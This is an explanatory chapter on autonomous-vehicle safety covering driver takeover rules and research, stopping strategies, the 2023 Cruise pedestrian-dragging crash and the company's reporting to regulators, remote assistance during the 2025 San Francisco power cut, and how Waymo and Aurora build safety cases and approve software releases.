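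Monitoring is easier at level 3, where the car only has to detect whether the person is available. UN Regulation No. 157, the older rules for level 3 motorway systems, requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat and belted in. The car must also detect at least two signs of wakefulness within the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate movement or a touch of the controls. A camera can detect fairly reliably whether someone is asleep or has climbed into the back, but it is harder to predict whether they will drive well a few seconds later.

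### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, gives a typical level 3 case. A system designed for motorway traffic jams encounters emergency workers diverting traffic to an exit, and prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

The driver has to hear or feel the warning, understand it, look up, put down whatever they are holding, and get their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals. They also have to work out what is happening on the road, including who is beside them and why the car wants help, then choose what to do and do it smoothly. These stages overlap, and people often grab the wheel before they understand the scene.

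UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) describes the activated system as "in primary control of the vehicle". If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop. It must strengthen the warning within the first four seconds. A later amendment allows cars approved under the regulation to drive at up to 130 km/h, a speed at which they cover 361 metres in ten seconds. Except for the ten-second allowance, the times in this table are illustrative.

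| Stage | Seconds after the request | Distance travelled at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 1 | 36 m |
| Hands on the wheel | 3 | 108 m |
| Understands the scene | 7 | 253 m |
| Ten-second allowance ends | 10 | 361 m |

The system has to keep driving for all of that distance, and it has to respond to hazards as well as hold its lane. Suppose its sensors detect a stopped lorry 200 metres ahead. The car will reach it in 5.5 seconds, when the person may have their hands on the wheel but not yet understand why they were asked to take over. The car can stop in about 130 metres by braking at 5 m/s². A takeover request is useless for a danger like this one, so the ADS has to brake by itself.

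Takeover requests work better for events the car can predict, such as an exit or the end of the mapped road. For a planned event, Regulation No. 157 requires the car to issue the request early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. After a severe failure, however, the car may start its emergency stop immediately.

### What takeover experiments measure

Researchers have mostly measured *takeover time*, the time from the car's request to take over until the driver steers, brakes or switches the automation off. The definition varies slightly between studies.

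*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. In a simulator, 26 drivers travelled on a motorway at 70 mph and were asked to take over at various points. When they had only been watching the system, their median time was 4.6 seconds, ranging from 2.0 to 25.8. When they had been reading, the median was 6.1 seconds, ranging from 3.2 to 21.0. At 70 mph, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.8 seconds.

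Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found much shorter times in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies. The mean across experimental conditions was about 2.7 seconds, although the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they had been holding a phone or tablet or doing a visual task.

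These two results are compatible because most of the studies in the meta-analysis staged something urgent, and people hurry when they see an obstacle coming. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers had no reason to hurry, so their slowest times were partly a choice. Those times don't show that anyone *needed* 25 seconds, or that ten seconds is enough. A developer who designs for the average of 2.7 seconds will give many drivers too little time, and Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times vary more when the average is longer. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and many had just practised. Someone who gets one request a month, in a real car, after an hour of television, will probably be slower.

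BSI's *Fallback user* (2023) defines a fallback user as someone who can take over within a time appropriate to the activities the system allows, and it sets no fixed number of seconds. A car that lets people type on a laptop would therefore have to give them longer than one that only lets them look out of the window. This definition fits the evidence better than a fixed ten seconds, but it is harder for an authority to check.

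Takeover time alone can be a misleading measure, because a driver can take over quickly but badly. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave some drivers five seconds' notice of an obstacle and others seven. The drivers with five seconds reacted sooner, but they braked more and checked their mirrors less.

A driver's steering can remain unsteady after the takeover itself. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, *Transition to manual* (2014), drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, during which a car at 130 km/h would travel well over a kilometre. The drivers weren't out of control for all that time, but they kept to their lane less well than they did once they had recovered, and a sudden hazard would have been harder to handle.

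*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving on Public Roads* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024) reports similar results from real roads. Thirty people went out in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden human did the driving. When the request to take over came, people looked first at the instrument panel, where the message was, rather than at the road. Their attention to the road ahead took more than 15 seconds to return to its normal level, and some had taken control well before that. Designers can at least fix the warning so that it doesn't draw drivers' eyes away from the road.

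To show that its handover is safe, a developer needs to report both how long people take to resume control and how they drive for the next half minute or so. The results should include those who were slowest to take over and those who were doing the most absorbing activity the car permits.

### The handover in the 2026 UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the text, now UN Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. The regulation stands unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months.

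The rules divide automated features into two kinds. An *ADSF-1* feature can rely on a fallback user to take over, while an *ADSF-2* feature does not require one. ADSF-1 corresponds roughly to SAE level 3 and ADSF-2 to level 4 and above, so the numbers don't refer to SAE levels 1 and 2. SAE International pointed out in an April paper on the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), that a car with an ADSF-2 feature may well have people aboard. Some descriptions wrongly take ADSF-2 to mean an empty vehicle. If one of the people aboard wants to drive, the car needs a safe way to hand over control, but it can't depend on that person agreeing to take over.

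Regulation No. 185 calls the handover a *deactivation procedure*, which either the system or the user can start. The fallback user must be inside the vehicle. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary that cites the UN text, this person must be correctly seated, able to drive and touching the steering control before the procedure finishes.

The regulation also has a test for whether the user is "suitably engaged". Part of it is that the user's gaze is on "the" area relevant to the driving task, a wording that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists among corrections proposed in May. In practice, then, the car checks eyes and hands. These are the same two signs that were present in all those drivers on the test track who hit the obstacle anyway. (That experiment was about supervisors, so it doesn't carry over exactly. A person who has just received a loud request knows that the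 car wants something from them.)

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have asked for changes. They submitted a group of amendments for a meeting in Sydney on 6 to 9 October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. On "suitably engaged", they want three things:

- The user should be in a physical position to operate the driving controls. The explanatory paper says this would replace the requirement to touch the wheel.
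- Looking at any of several relevant areas should count, which would let a driver check the mirrors.
- The user should have shown an appropriate response to the transfer of control.

The last of these seems the most valuable because it covers what the person does, not only where their eyes and hands are. It is also the hardest to test. On a straight, empty road, the appropriate response may be to hold the wheel still, and a confused person might do the same.

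Under the other amendments, the car would have to signal throughout the handover with a light or display plus a sound or vibration, and make the signals stronger if the user wasn't re-engaging in time. It would switch off any film or game that it had allowed only because the system was driving. An early notice, such as "exit in two minutes", would not count as the start of the procedure, so a manufacturer could use one to give people more time to prepare.

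During the handover, the system would keep the car under safe control and gradually reduce its own steering and braking as the user took over. If the car began to respond unsafely, the system could increase its control again. This is probably the best way to handle those unsteady first seconds, but it makes it less clear who is driving when investigators would most want to know. The FIA, the international motoring federation, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility shouldn't pass to the user while the system is performing the driving task. A gradual handover would need a precise moment at which responsibility passes, and a record of that moment.

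If the user still wasn't suitably engaged when time ran out, the car would end the handover and bring itself to a stop, though it could keep driving if the user had asked to drive. Either way, it would have to tell the user promptly what had happened and why. An ADSF-1 car would also have to stop by itself if it never had enough time for a safe handover. An ADSF-2 car would begin a handover only if it judged that the user was available to drive. The proposers worry that the present text could be read as requiring the car to begin a handover whenever somebody asks, presumably even if that person is drunk.

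None of this is in force. The group that will consider amendments first meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. The first cars approved under Regulation No. 185 may therefore hand control to their drivers under the June wording.

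## Stopping without a driver and calling for remote help

A driverless car that can't carry on has to stop by itself and may then need advice from a person elsewhere before it can move again. The developer therefore has to show that its cars stop in sensible places and that someone will answer when a car requests help.

### Choosing where to stop

After a fault, the automated driving system (ADS) can stop in its lane, pull over, or keep driving to a safer place. Each option requires more working equipment than the one before it.

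| Choice | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, enough steering to follow the lane, and power and a basic computer for several seconds | Other traffic hits the car, or the car blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | The same, plus sensors facing sideways and backwards and a computer that can plan a lane change | The car hits someone it hasn't detected |
| Continue to a safer place | Nearly normal sensing, computing, steering and braking, for minutes | A second fault on the way |

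Each of these functions needs a backup that the same fault can't disable. Two brake controllers that share one battery will both fail if the battery does. A car with two computers but only one steering motor may still be able to stop if that motor fails, but it can't pull over. The backup also has to last until the car stops. A car at 30 m/s that brakes gently at 3 m/s² stops in ten seconds, but if it drives on to the next exit, the backup battery may have to last for minutes.

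The robotaxi company Cruise sorted faults into five "degraded states", according to a report by the engineering consultancy Exponent that Cruise (2024) made public. In the mildest state, the car finished its shift. In the second, it completed its trip under tighter limits and went back for repair. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, a backup system slowed the car gradually and steered it clear of places such as intersections. In the fifth, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

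That scheme ranks faults by what the car can still do, but the best choice also depends on the car's surroundings. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane and waits 15 minutes for a tow truck, while 1,500 vehicles an hour approach in that lane. About 375 drivers have to avoid it. If one driver in 50,000 fails to, the chance of a crash is about 0.75%. If pulling over with a weakened rear sensor carries a 0.1% risk, the car should pull over. On a city street, with traffic at 15 mph and cyclists passing on the inside, stopping in the lane may be safer. On a railway crossing, stopping is worse than almost any alternative.

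Regulators haven't settled how to judge these choices. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a UK paper from September 2026 treats as open questions how to define the "mitigated risk condition" (the UN's term for the stopped state), how to assess its risk and what the vehicle must do afterwards. The paper lists collisions among the reasons for such a stop, and Cruise's worst incident began with a collision.

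### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was crossing Market Street in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian had stepped into the far crosswalk against the signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The times below come from Exponent's analysis.

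| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The ADS begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

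Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian, and that the ADS might not have avoided her either, even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command given up to 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented contact. That left the ADS about two seconds after the Nissan hit her to issue the command. The ADS had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian accurately, but it didn't allow for a collision between them when it planned its path.

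The more serious failure came after the impact. The lidar sensors that the collision detector relied on had only the woman's raised leg in view, so the ADS located her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact of this kind it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the car started moving again to find a better place to stop.

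The car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras could see her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the automated driving system briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them. The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the system treated as a fault. Cruise's chief executive reportedly told colleagues that the cars were programmed to search for a place to stop for up to 100 feet or a full block.

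Clearing the road after a minor collision is often sensible, but here the decision depended on an uncertain estimate of which side of the car had been hit, and one possible mistake was far more harmful than the other. If moving with a person underneath is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a city lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 1,000. An ADS that has just hit something the size of a person and then lost track of it doesn't have enough evidence to put the chance that low. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

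Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and wrote a software update that, it said, would have kept the car stationary.

### What Cruise told regulators

Within hours, Cruise's staff worked out what had happened. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director posted in an internal channel that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise briefed officials later that morning, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate.

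Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue". The team still planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. In three of that day's meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. Cruise also kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even hours after its communications staff knew this was wrong.

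NHTSA received the full video that day, but Cruise's written report left out the dragging, and so did another report ten days after the crash. California's DMV waited ten days for its copy of the video. The state's Public Utilities Commission received a copy on 19 October, with written answers that described the pull-over but did not mention the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere. Its chief executive and chief product officer left, as did nine other people, including leaders in its legal, government affairs and safety teams. In December the company cut 24% of its workforce. NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required regular reports on Cruise's mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years.

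Whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone is disputed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence didn't establish an intention to deceive. It had interviewed 88 of Cruise's employees and contractors but none of the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of conditions in exchange for deferred prosecution. The firm's finding and the charge can both be true, because the firm was writing mostly about the spoken briefings and the charge concerned a written report, but the admission makes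 the firm's conclusion look generous to Cruise.

Cruise also didn't speak to its remote staff, who included some of its best witnesses, until at least eight days after the crash. According to interview notes, two remote assistance workers in Arizona had noticed the car moving after the impact, and one could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel couldn't verify this because one worker declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

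### Four kinds of remote support

People who work with driverless cars from a distance do several different jobs. Another UK paper, presented to the UN's automated driving group in October 2026 and also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, separates four:

- *Remote termination* disables automated driving features until someone lifts the order.
- *Remote fleet management* means observing vehicles without doing any of the driving.
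- *Remote assistance* gives the ADS information while it continues to drive.
- *Remote driving* means that a person elsewhere performs the driving task.

Remote driving needs a faster connection than remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 60 mph, a car covers about 8 metres in that time. The same delay hardly matters when someone is suggesting a route round a fallen tree for a stopped car.

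Under the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a remote operator "shall not drive" the vehicle, according to the text quoted by the French transport directorate DGITM (2024). Proposed guidance for the 2026 UN rules, published by UNECE, similarly describes remote intervention as support for a system that continues to perform the whole driving task.

American companies differ on whether remote staff can drive a car. Tesla told Markey, a Democratic senator who questioned seven developers in February 2026, that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo says its agents never steer or drive, but The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a special response team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle. Particle News's summary of Waymo's letter gives the speed as 2 mph. Even at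 that speed, this is remote driving if a person steers and watches for obstacles, but it may count as assistance if the ADS still does both.

### How a car asks for help

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described the process in its reply to Markey. When a truck meets something that would benefit from human judgement, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania, who offers information or advice. The ADS follows the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

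At May Mobility, another of the seven companies, the vehicle can propose a move outside its pre-approved behaviour, and the remote agent approves it or suggests something else. The ADS can still delay, adjust or reject the agent's suggestion. All seven companies told Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. This is doubtful, because federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

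Waymo (2026) has disclosed the most about staffing. In February it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo was the only one of the seven developers with remote staff overseas. Those staff need a local driving licence but not an American one.

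None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its cars need help, but Waymo's figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars get. In a week, seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work, and the cars gave about 400,000 rides. Even if the agents were never idle, they could have spent an average of at most 1.8 minutes on each ride. The true average must be lower, so Waymo's cars do most of their driving without help. But the figures don't rule out one short request on every trip.

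Markey's office heavily emphasized differences in network delay, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. For remote assistance, the wait for someone to become available is probably more important. Markey had also asked how long a human takes to begin responding to a request, but his office's report gives no figure for any company.

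### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

Waymo programs its cars to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But a car would sometimes request confirmation from a person that it was safe to go, a precaution from the company's early deployments. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that these requests arrived in a "concentrated spike" and formed a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service,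 had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Besides causing traffic jams, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, according to a report from a later city hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the power company that had started the incident. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews, so crews had to wait longer to report a blocked road.

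Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The two are hard to separate here because engineers had chosen when the cars should request help and where they should wait for an answer. Pausing at a dark intersection is a sensible precaution for one car, but it can block traffic across a city when a hundred cars do it.

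### Why the queue grew

The average number of remote workers busy is the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. For example, if 600 requests arrive an hour, or ten a minute, and each takes one minute, an average of ten workers are busy.

Ten people wouldn't be quite enough, since requests sometimes bunch together by chance. A common rule of thumb adds about twice the square root of the average, which gives 16. A larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare people. With four times as many cars, the average rises to 40, and the rule gives about 53 people rather than 64, which is four times 16. This saving only applies when cars get stuck for unrelated reasons.

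In a power cut, the cars all get stuck for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive evenly over ten minutes, and each takes two minutes because the scene is more confusing than usual. Handling them as they arrive would occupy 200 people, 20 times as many as on an ordinary day. If 70 people were on duty and all were free, clearing the requests would take about 29 minutes, and the last car would wait about 19 minutes for an answer. Meanwhile, the stuck cars would block others, which would then need help too.

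Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received that day or how many people were answering them. But a company that kept 200 people ready for such an emergency would have about 190 of them idle the rest of the time, so reducing the number of requests is a better remedy than hiring more people to answer them.

Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". In effect, one message to the whole fleet replaces hundreds of separate remote answers. This should shorten the queue considerably, but the confirmation checks presumably caught some mistakes, and Waymo hasn't said how often its cars would misjudge a dark intersection without them. A company can also stop accepting trips as soon as requests for help begin to pile up, instead of waiting until stopped cars fill the streets.

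Answering remote help requests faster doesn't always free the cars. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to move them in a particular order. A remote assistant who deals with each car separately could give correct advice to a car that can't follow it because another car is in the way.

Extra staff can't help if the connection fails. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the road. Cars therefore need to be able to clear important routes without waiting for an answer. They would again have to choose a stopping place by themselves, when other stopped cars may have filled many of the usual places.

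After the power cut, Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, argued that remote assistance needs regulation (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). The UK's October 2026 paper suggests that the UN might set requirements for what an ADS does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. NHTSA is considering a chapter on remote assistance in its guidance for developers, but the guidance is voluntary and open for comment until at least July 2027.

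## Building the safety case and approving a release

Operating limits, simulation, road miles and plans for stopping each supply part of the evidence for a launch. Someone still has to decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that the service is safe enough, and write down the reasons in what is called a safety case.

In older industries, people often wrote safety cases only after a disaster, such as the 1988 fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The usual definition for self-driving vehicles comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. As quoted by Favarò and colleagues (2023), it defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for a system's safety in a given use and environment. A case for robotaxis in Phoenix therefore doesn't cover lorries in Texas, even if both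 run the same software.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car avoids pedestrians at night". The *evidence* is the test results, road records and analyses. The *argument* is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out. A developer with 10,000 passed tests still has to explain why the tests resemble the streets where the car will drive.

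A good case also lists *defeaters*, which are facts that would undermine the claim, either by showing that it is false or by showing only that the evidence doesn't support it.

Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxi, on city streets with limits up to 40 mph and in dry weather, avoids pedestrians at night at least as well as an attentive human driver. Part of the case might look like this, with invented numbers:

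| Argument | Evidence | Limits of the evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects people early enough to stop | On a dark track, it detected mannequins in dark clothing from at least 80 m in all 600 runs | The mannequins stood upright and the sensors were clean | The car detects people who are crouching or pushing a bicycle much later |
| It keeps track of where they are going | In 6,000 night-time encounters with a safety driver aboard, it never lost track of a person near its path | Only 300 of the encounters were on unlit streets | The software discards a person's earlier positions whenever it reclassifies them |
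| It brakes or steers in time | In 2,000 simulated conflicts, it hit fewer pedestrians than a model of an attentive driver, in every type of conflict | Engineers have checked the simulated lidar against only a few fabrics | Black wool reflects less laser light than the simulator assumes |
| It copes with a fault | With any one sensor switched off, it slowed down enough to stop within the distance it could see | The tests covered one fault at a time | Two sensors share a power supply |

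At 40 mph, with a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 36 metres to stop, so detecting someone at 80 metres leaves a wide margin. Uber's test car in Tempe also detected Elaine Herzberg from far enough away to stop, but its software had the fault in the second row, so good evidence for early detection wouldn't have prevented her death.

A weakness listed in the limits column can become a restriction on where the car may drive. With no failures in 6,000 encounters, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05%. For the 300 encounters on unlit streets, it is 1%, which is 20 times higher. If the developer finds 1% too high, it can collect more encounters on unlit streets or narrow the claim to lit ones, which would also restrict the car to lit streets at night.

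### How Waymo organises its case

Waymo's method is the best documented, although the company hasn't published the safety case itself. The case covers the whole ride-hailing service, including dispatch, roadside help and remote assistance.

Favarò and colleagues sort hazards by where they come from:

- *Architectural* hazards come from how the vehicle is built. An example is a blind spot caused by the placement of the sensors.
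- *Behavioural* hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist.
- *Operational* hazards come from running the service. A stranger might get into the car, for instance.

The remedy can be a different type from the hazard. Engineers can address a blind spot by moving a sensor or by programming the car to slow down wherever something blocks its view.

For each of its testing methods, Waymo then claims that the pass mark is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. It sets out the supporting arguments in a table with columns for context, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments.

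Waymo calls its check on all this a *case credibility assessment*. Reviewers ask whether each criterion and its target are reasonable, and whether all the criteria together are enough to support the overall claim. They ask whether each method was rigorous and covered enough situations. They also check that staff do the work as the documents describe.

To look for gaps in the evidence about driving behaviour, Waymo maps each method along five dimensions:

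- how severe the harm could be
- whether the Waymo or another road user started the conflict
- which skill the method tests: obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the car's equipment is working properly
- whether the method judges single events or overall rates

On this map, collision-avoidance testing doesn't cover conflicts that the Waymo itself starts, so another method has to cover them. The map helps find untested situations, but it doesn't show how well the car performs in tested ones.

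### The twelve release criteria

In its safety case, Waymo argues that its way of approving releases is sound. In the release review, it applies that method to one version of the software, on a particular vehicle and in particular places. Favarò and colleagues published the twelve criteria for that review in 2025. This table groups them for convenience.

| Group | Criterion | What reviewers check |
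|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduced each risk that exceeds its target |
| Engineering | Cybersecurity | How hard each known weakness would be to exploit, and how much harm an attack could do |
| Engineering | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each written requirement, and how risky any gaps are |
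| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance testing | Results against a model driver in conflicts that others start |
| Predicted driving | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Predicted driving | Impeded progress | How often, and for how long, cars stop, crawl or get stranded where they shouldn't |
| Predicted driving | Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and how often cars break the rules that matter most |
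| Predicted driving | Vulnerable road users | Combined results for pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Predicted driving | High-severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones still turn up |
| Known problems and live service | Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have judged each bug by its worst plausible outcome and dealt with it |
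| Known problems and live service | Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed every remaining risk above "very low" and are meeting the deadlines for resolving it |
| Known problems and live service | Field safety | Whether staff can spot new problems in service and suspend all or part of it |

Several of the criteria measure whether people have finished a piece of work, and have little to do with how well the car drives. A release with excellent driving scores can therefore fall short because a hazard analysis is incomplete.

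Without the criterion on impeded progress, a car could do well on the other criteria by stopping whenever it is unsure. Such a car would hit very few people, but it might block an ambulance, as Waymos did in the San Francisco power cut. Reviewers also estimate how many collisions the stopped cars will cause.

Waymo predicts collision risk by combining data on real collisions and near-collisions with simulations of what would have happened without a safety driver. Some of the data come from earlier releases whose behaviour is still relevant.

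The list can change. Waymo usually introduces a new criterion for information only and may later add it to the formal review. It separately reviews whether its operations and incident teams can support a change, such as the move onto freeways.

### Judgement without a formula

Senior staff at Waymo weigh the twelve results together rather than combining them with a formula. Favarò and colleagues say a fully quantitative total isn't currently achievable. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but single events have sometimes been enough to block a deployment or restrict one already under way.

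Suppose a new release is expected to cause 10% fewer injuries than the old one, but its cars get stranded in the street twice as often. A committee can decide whether to approve it without stating how many stranded cars it would accept to prevent one injury, which a formula would have to specify. This flexibility helps with problems that nobody foresaw when writing the formula, but it makes it hard to check whether the committee applied the same standard last month, or when a launch was running late.

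Waymo also doesn't publish the targets. It sets or reconfirms them before each review, which should stop anyone from loosening them after seeing the results, but outsiders have to trust that it does this.

The closed-lane incidents show why this secrecy is a problem. If Waymo followed its published process in June 2026, its update for freeway work zones passed a review. Eight more incidents then happened in a little over five weeks that autumn. People outside the company can't tell whether the reviewers set the bar too low, relied on a bad prediction, or knowingly accepted the risk.

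It would probably be better to publish minimum scores for a few criteria and use judgement to decide whether to approve releases that meet them. Waymo already sets minimum scores within its collision-avoidance tests.

### Who approves a release, and on what terms

Approval goes through three tiers. *Methodology owners* each run one method, propose its targets, and report on how the release performed. A *steering committee* of senior technical staff and managers reviews those reports and drafts a recommendation. The *Safety Board* approves the targets and the release, and is accountable for the decision.

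The board also decides how the release goes into service. It can leave out parts of the operational design domain (ODD), such as denser fog, until there is more evidence. It can send the software to part of the fleet first, cap the miles the fleet may drive, and divide those miles between cities. Cities need separate treatment because a limit on rain that rarely matters in one may matter every week in another.

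A mileage cap limits how many crashes a new release can be expected to cause. Suppose the evidence for a release can rule out only rates above 0.5 serious crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so if the whole fleet received the release, the expected number of serious crashes in the first week could be as high as two. With a cap of 200,000 miles, the expected number is at most 0.1.

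The smaller release can still expose faults. If the software has a fault that appears on average once per 100,000 miles, there is an 86% chance that it will appear at least once in 200,000 miles. The full fleet would encounter it about 40 times in the same week. A cap limits the harm while the company checks its predictions, although it doesn't make any single mile safer. It works only if someone is watching closely enough to notice the fault.

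### Aurora's framework

Aurora, the driverless truck company, published its Safety Case Framework in 2021. The framework's top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and attacks, and the company is trustworthy.

Aurora draws its case as a tree in *goal structuring notation*, a standard diagram format in which claims branch into smaller claims, with evidence at the bottom. Waymo instead writes its case as tables in ordinary language, which Favarò and colleagues say makes it easier for staff to use and update.

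Aurora's published tree shows which topics the company thinks it must cover, so a reader can notice if one is missing, but it includes little of the evidence. Waymo's papers describe several of its tests in detail, with some results, but leave out most of the claims.

Before its driverless launch in 2025, Aurora also told investors what percentage of its safety case was complete, using a weighted score. The score is a reasonable way to track progress, but it doesn't measure safety, because a case that is 95% complete may still lack the claim about pedestrians.

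### What counts as safe enough

The top claim in a safety case needs a standard, and people have proposed several. Waymo uses the absence of unreasonable risk. The US statutory definition of motor vehicle safety also refers to "unreasonable risk", as Consumer Reports (2026) pointed out to federal regulators. In practice, the legal standard comes up mostly in disputes over defects, after a vehicle is on sale.

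A simpler standard is that the vehicles should crash less than human drivers do on average. The UN rules require them to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales consulted on both options and a third, that the vehicles should be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Some respondents thought all three were too low.

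The standards lead to different conclusions when a system has fewer crashes overall but makes mistakes that no careful driver would. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over some distance, including one road worker. A robotaxi fleet would injure 20 over the same distance, including five road workers hit by cars that drove into coned-off lanes.

The fleet easily passes the average standard, with 80% fewer injuries, but road workers are now five times as likely to get hurt. An average doesn't show who bears the risk, and whether the risk is shared fairly was another concern in the consultation.

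Whether the fleet meets the "competent and careful" standard depends on how the manufacturer applies it. The fleet passes if the manufacturer compares total injuries and careful drivers would injure 50 people, but it fails if the manufacturer compares its behaviour at a row of cones with what a careful driver would do there. The UNECE guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, gives examples of both approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour, without recommending either. The manufacturer could therefore choose between them, unless the approval authority objects.

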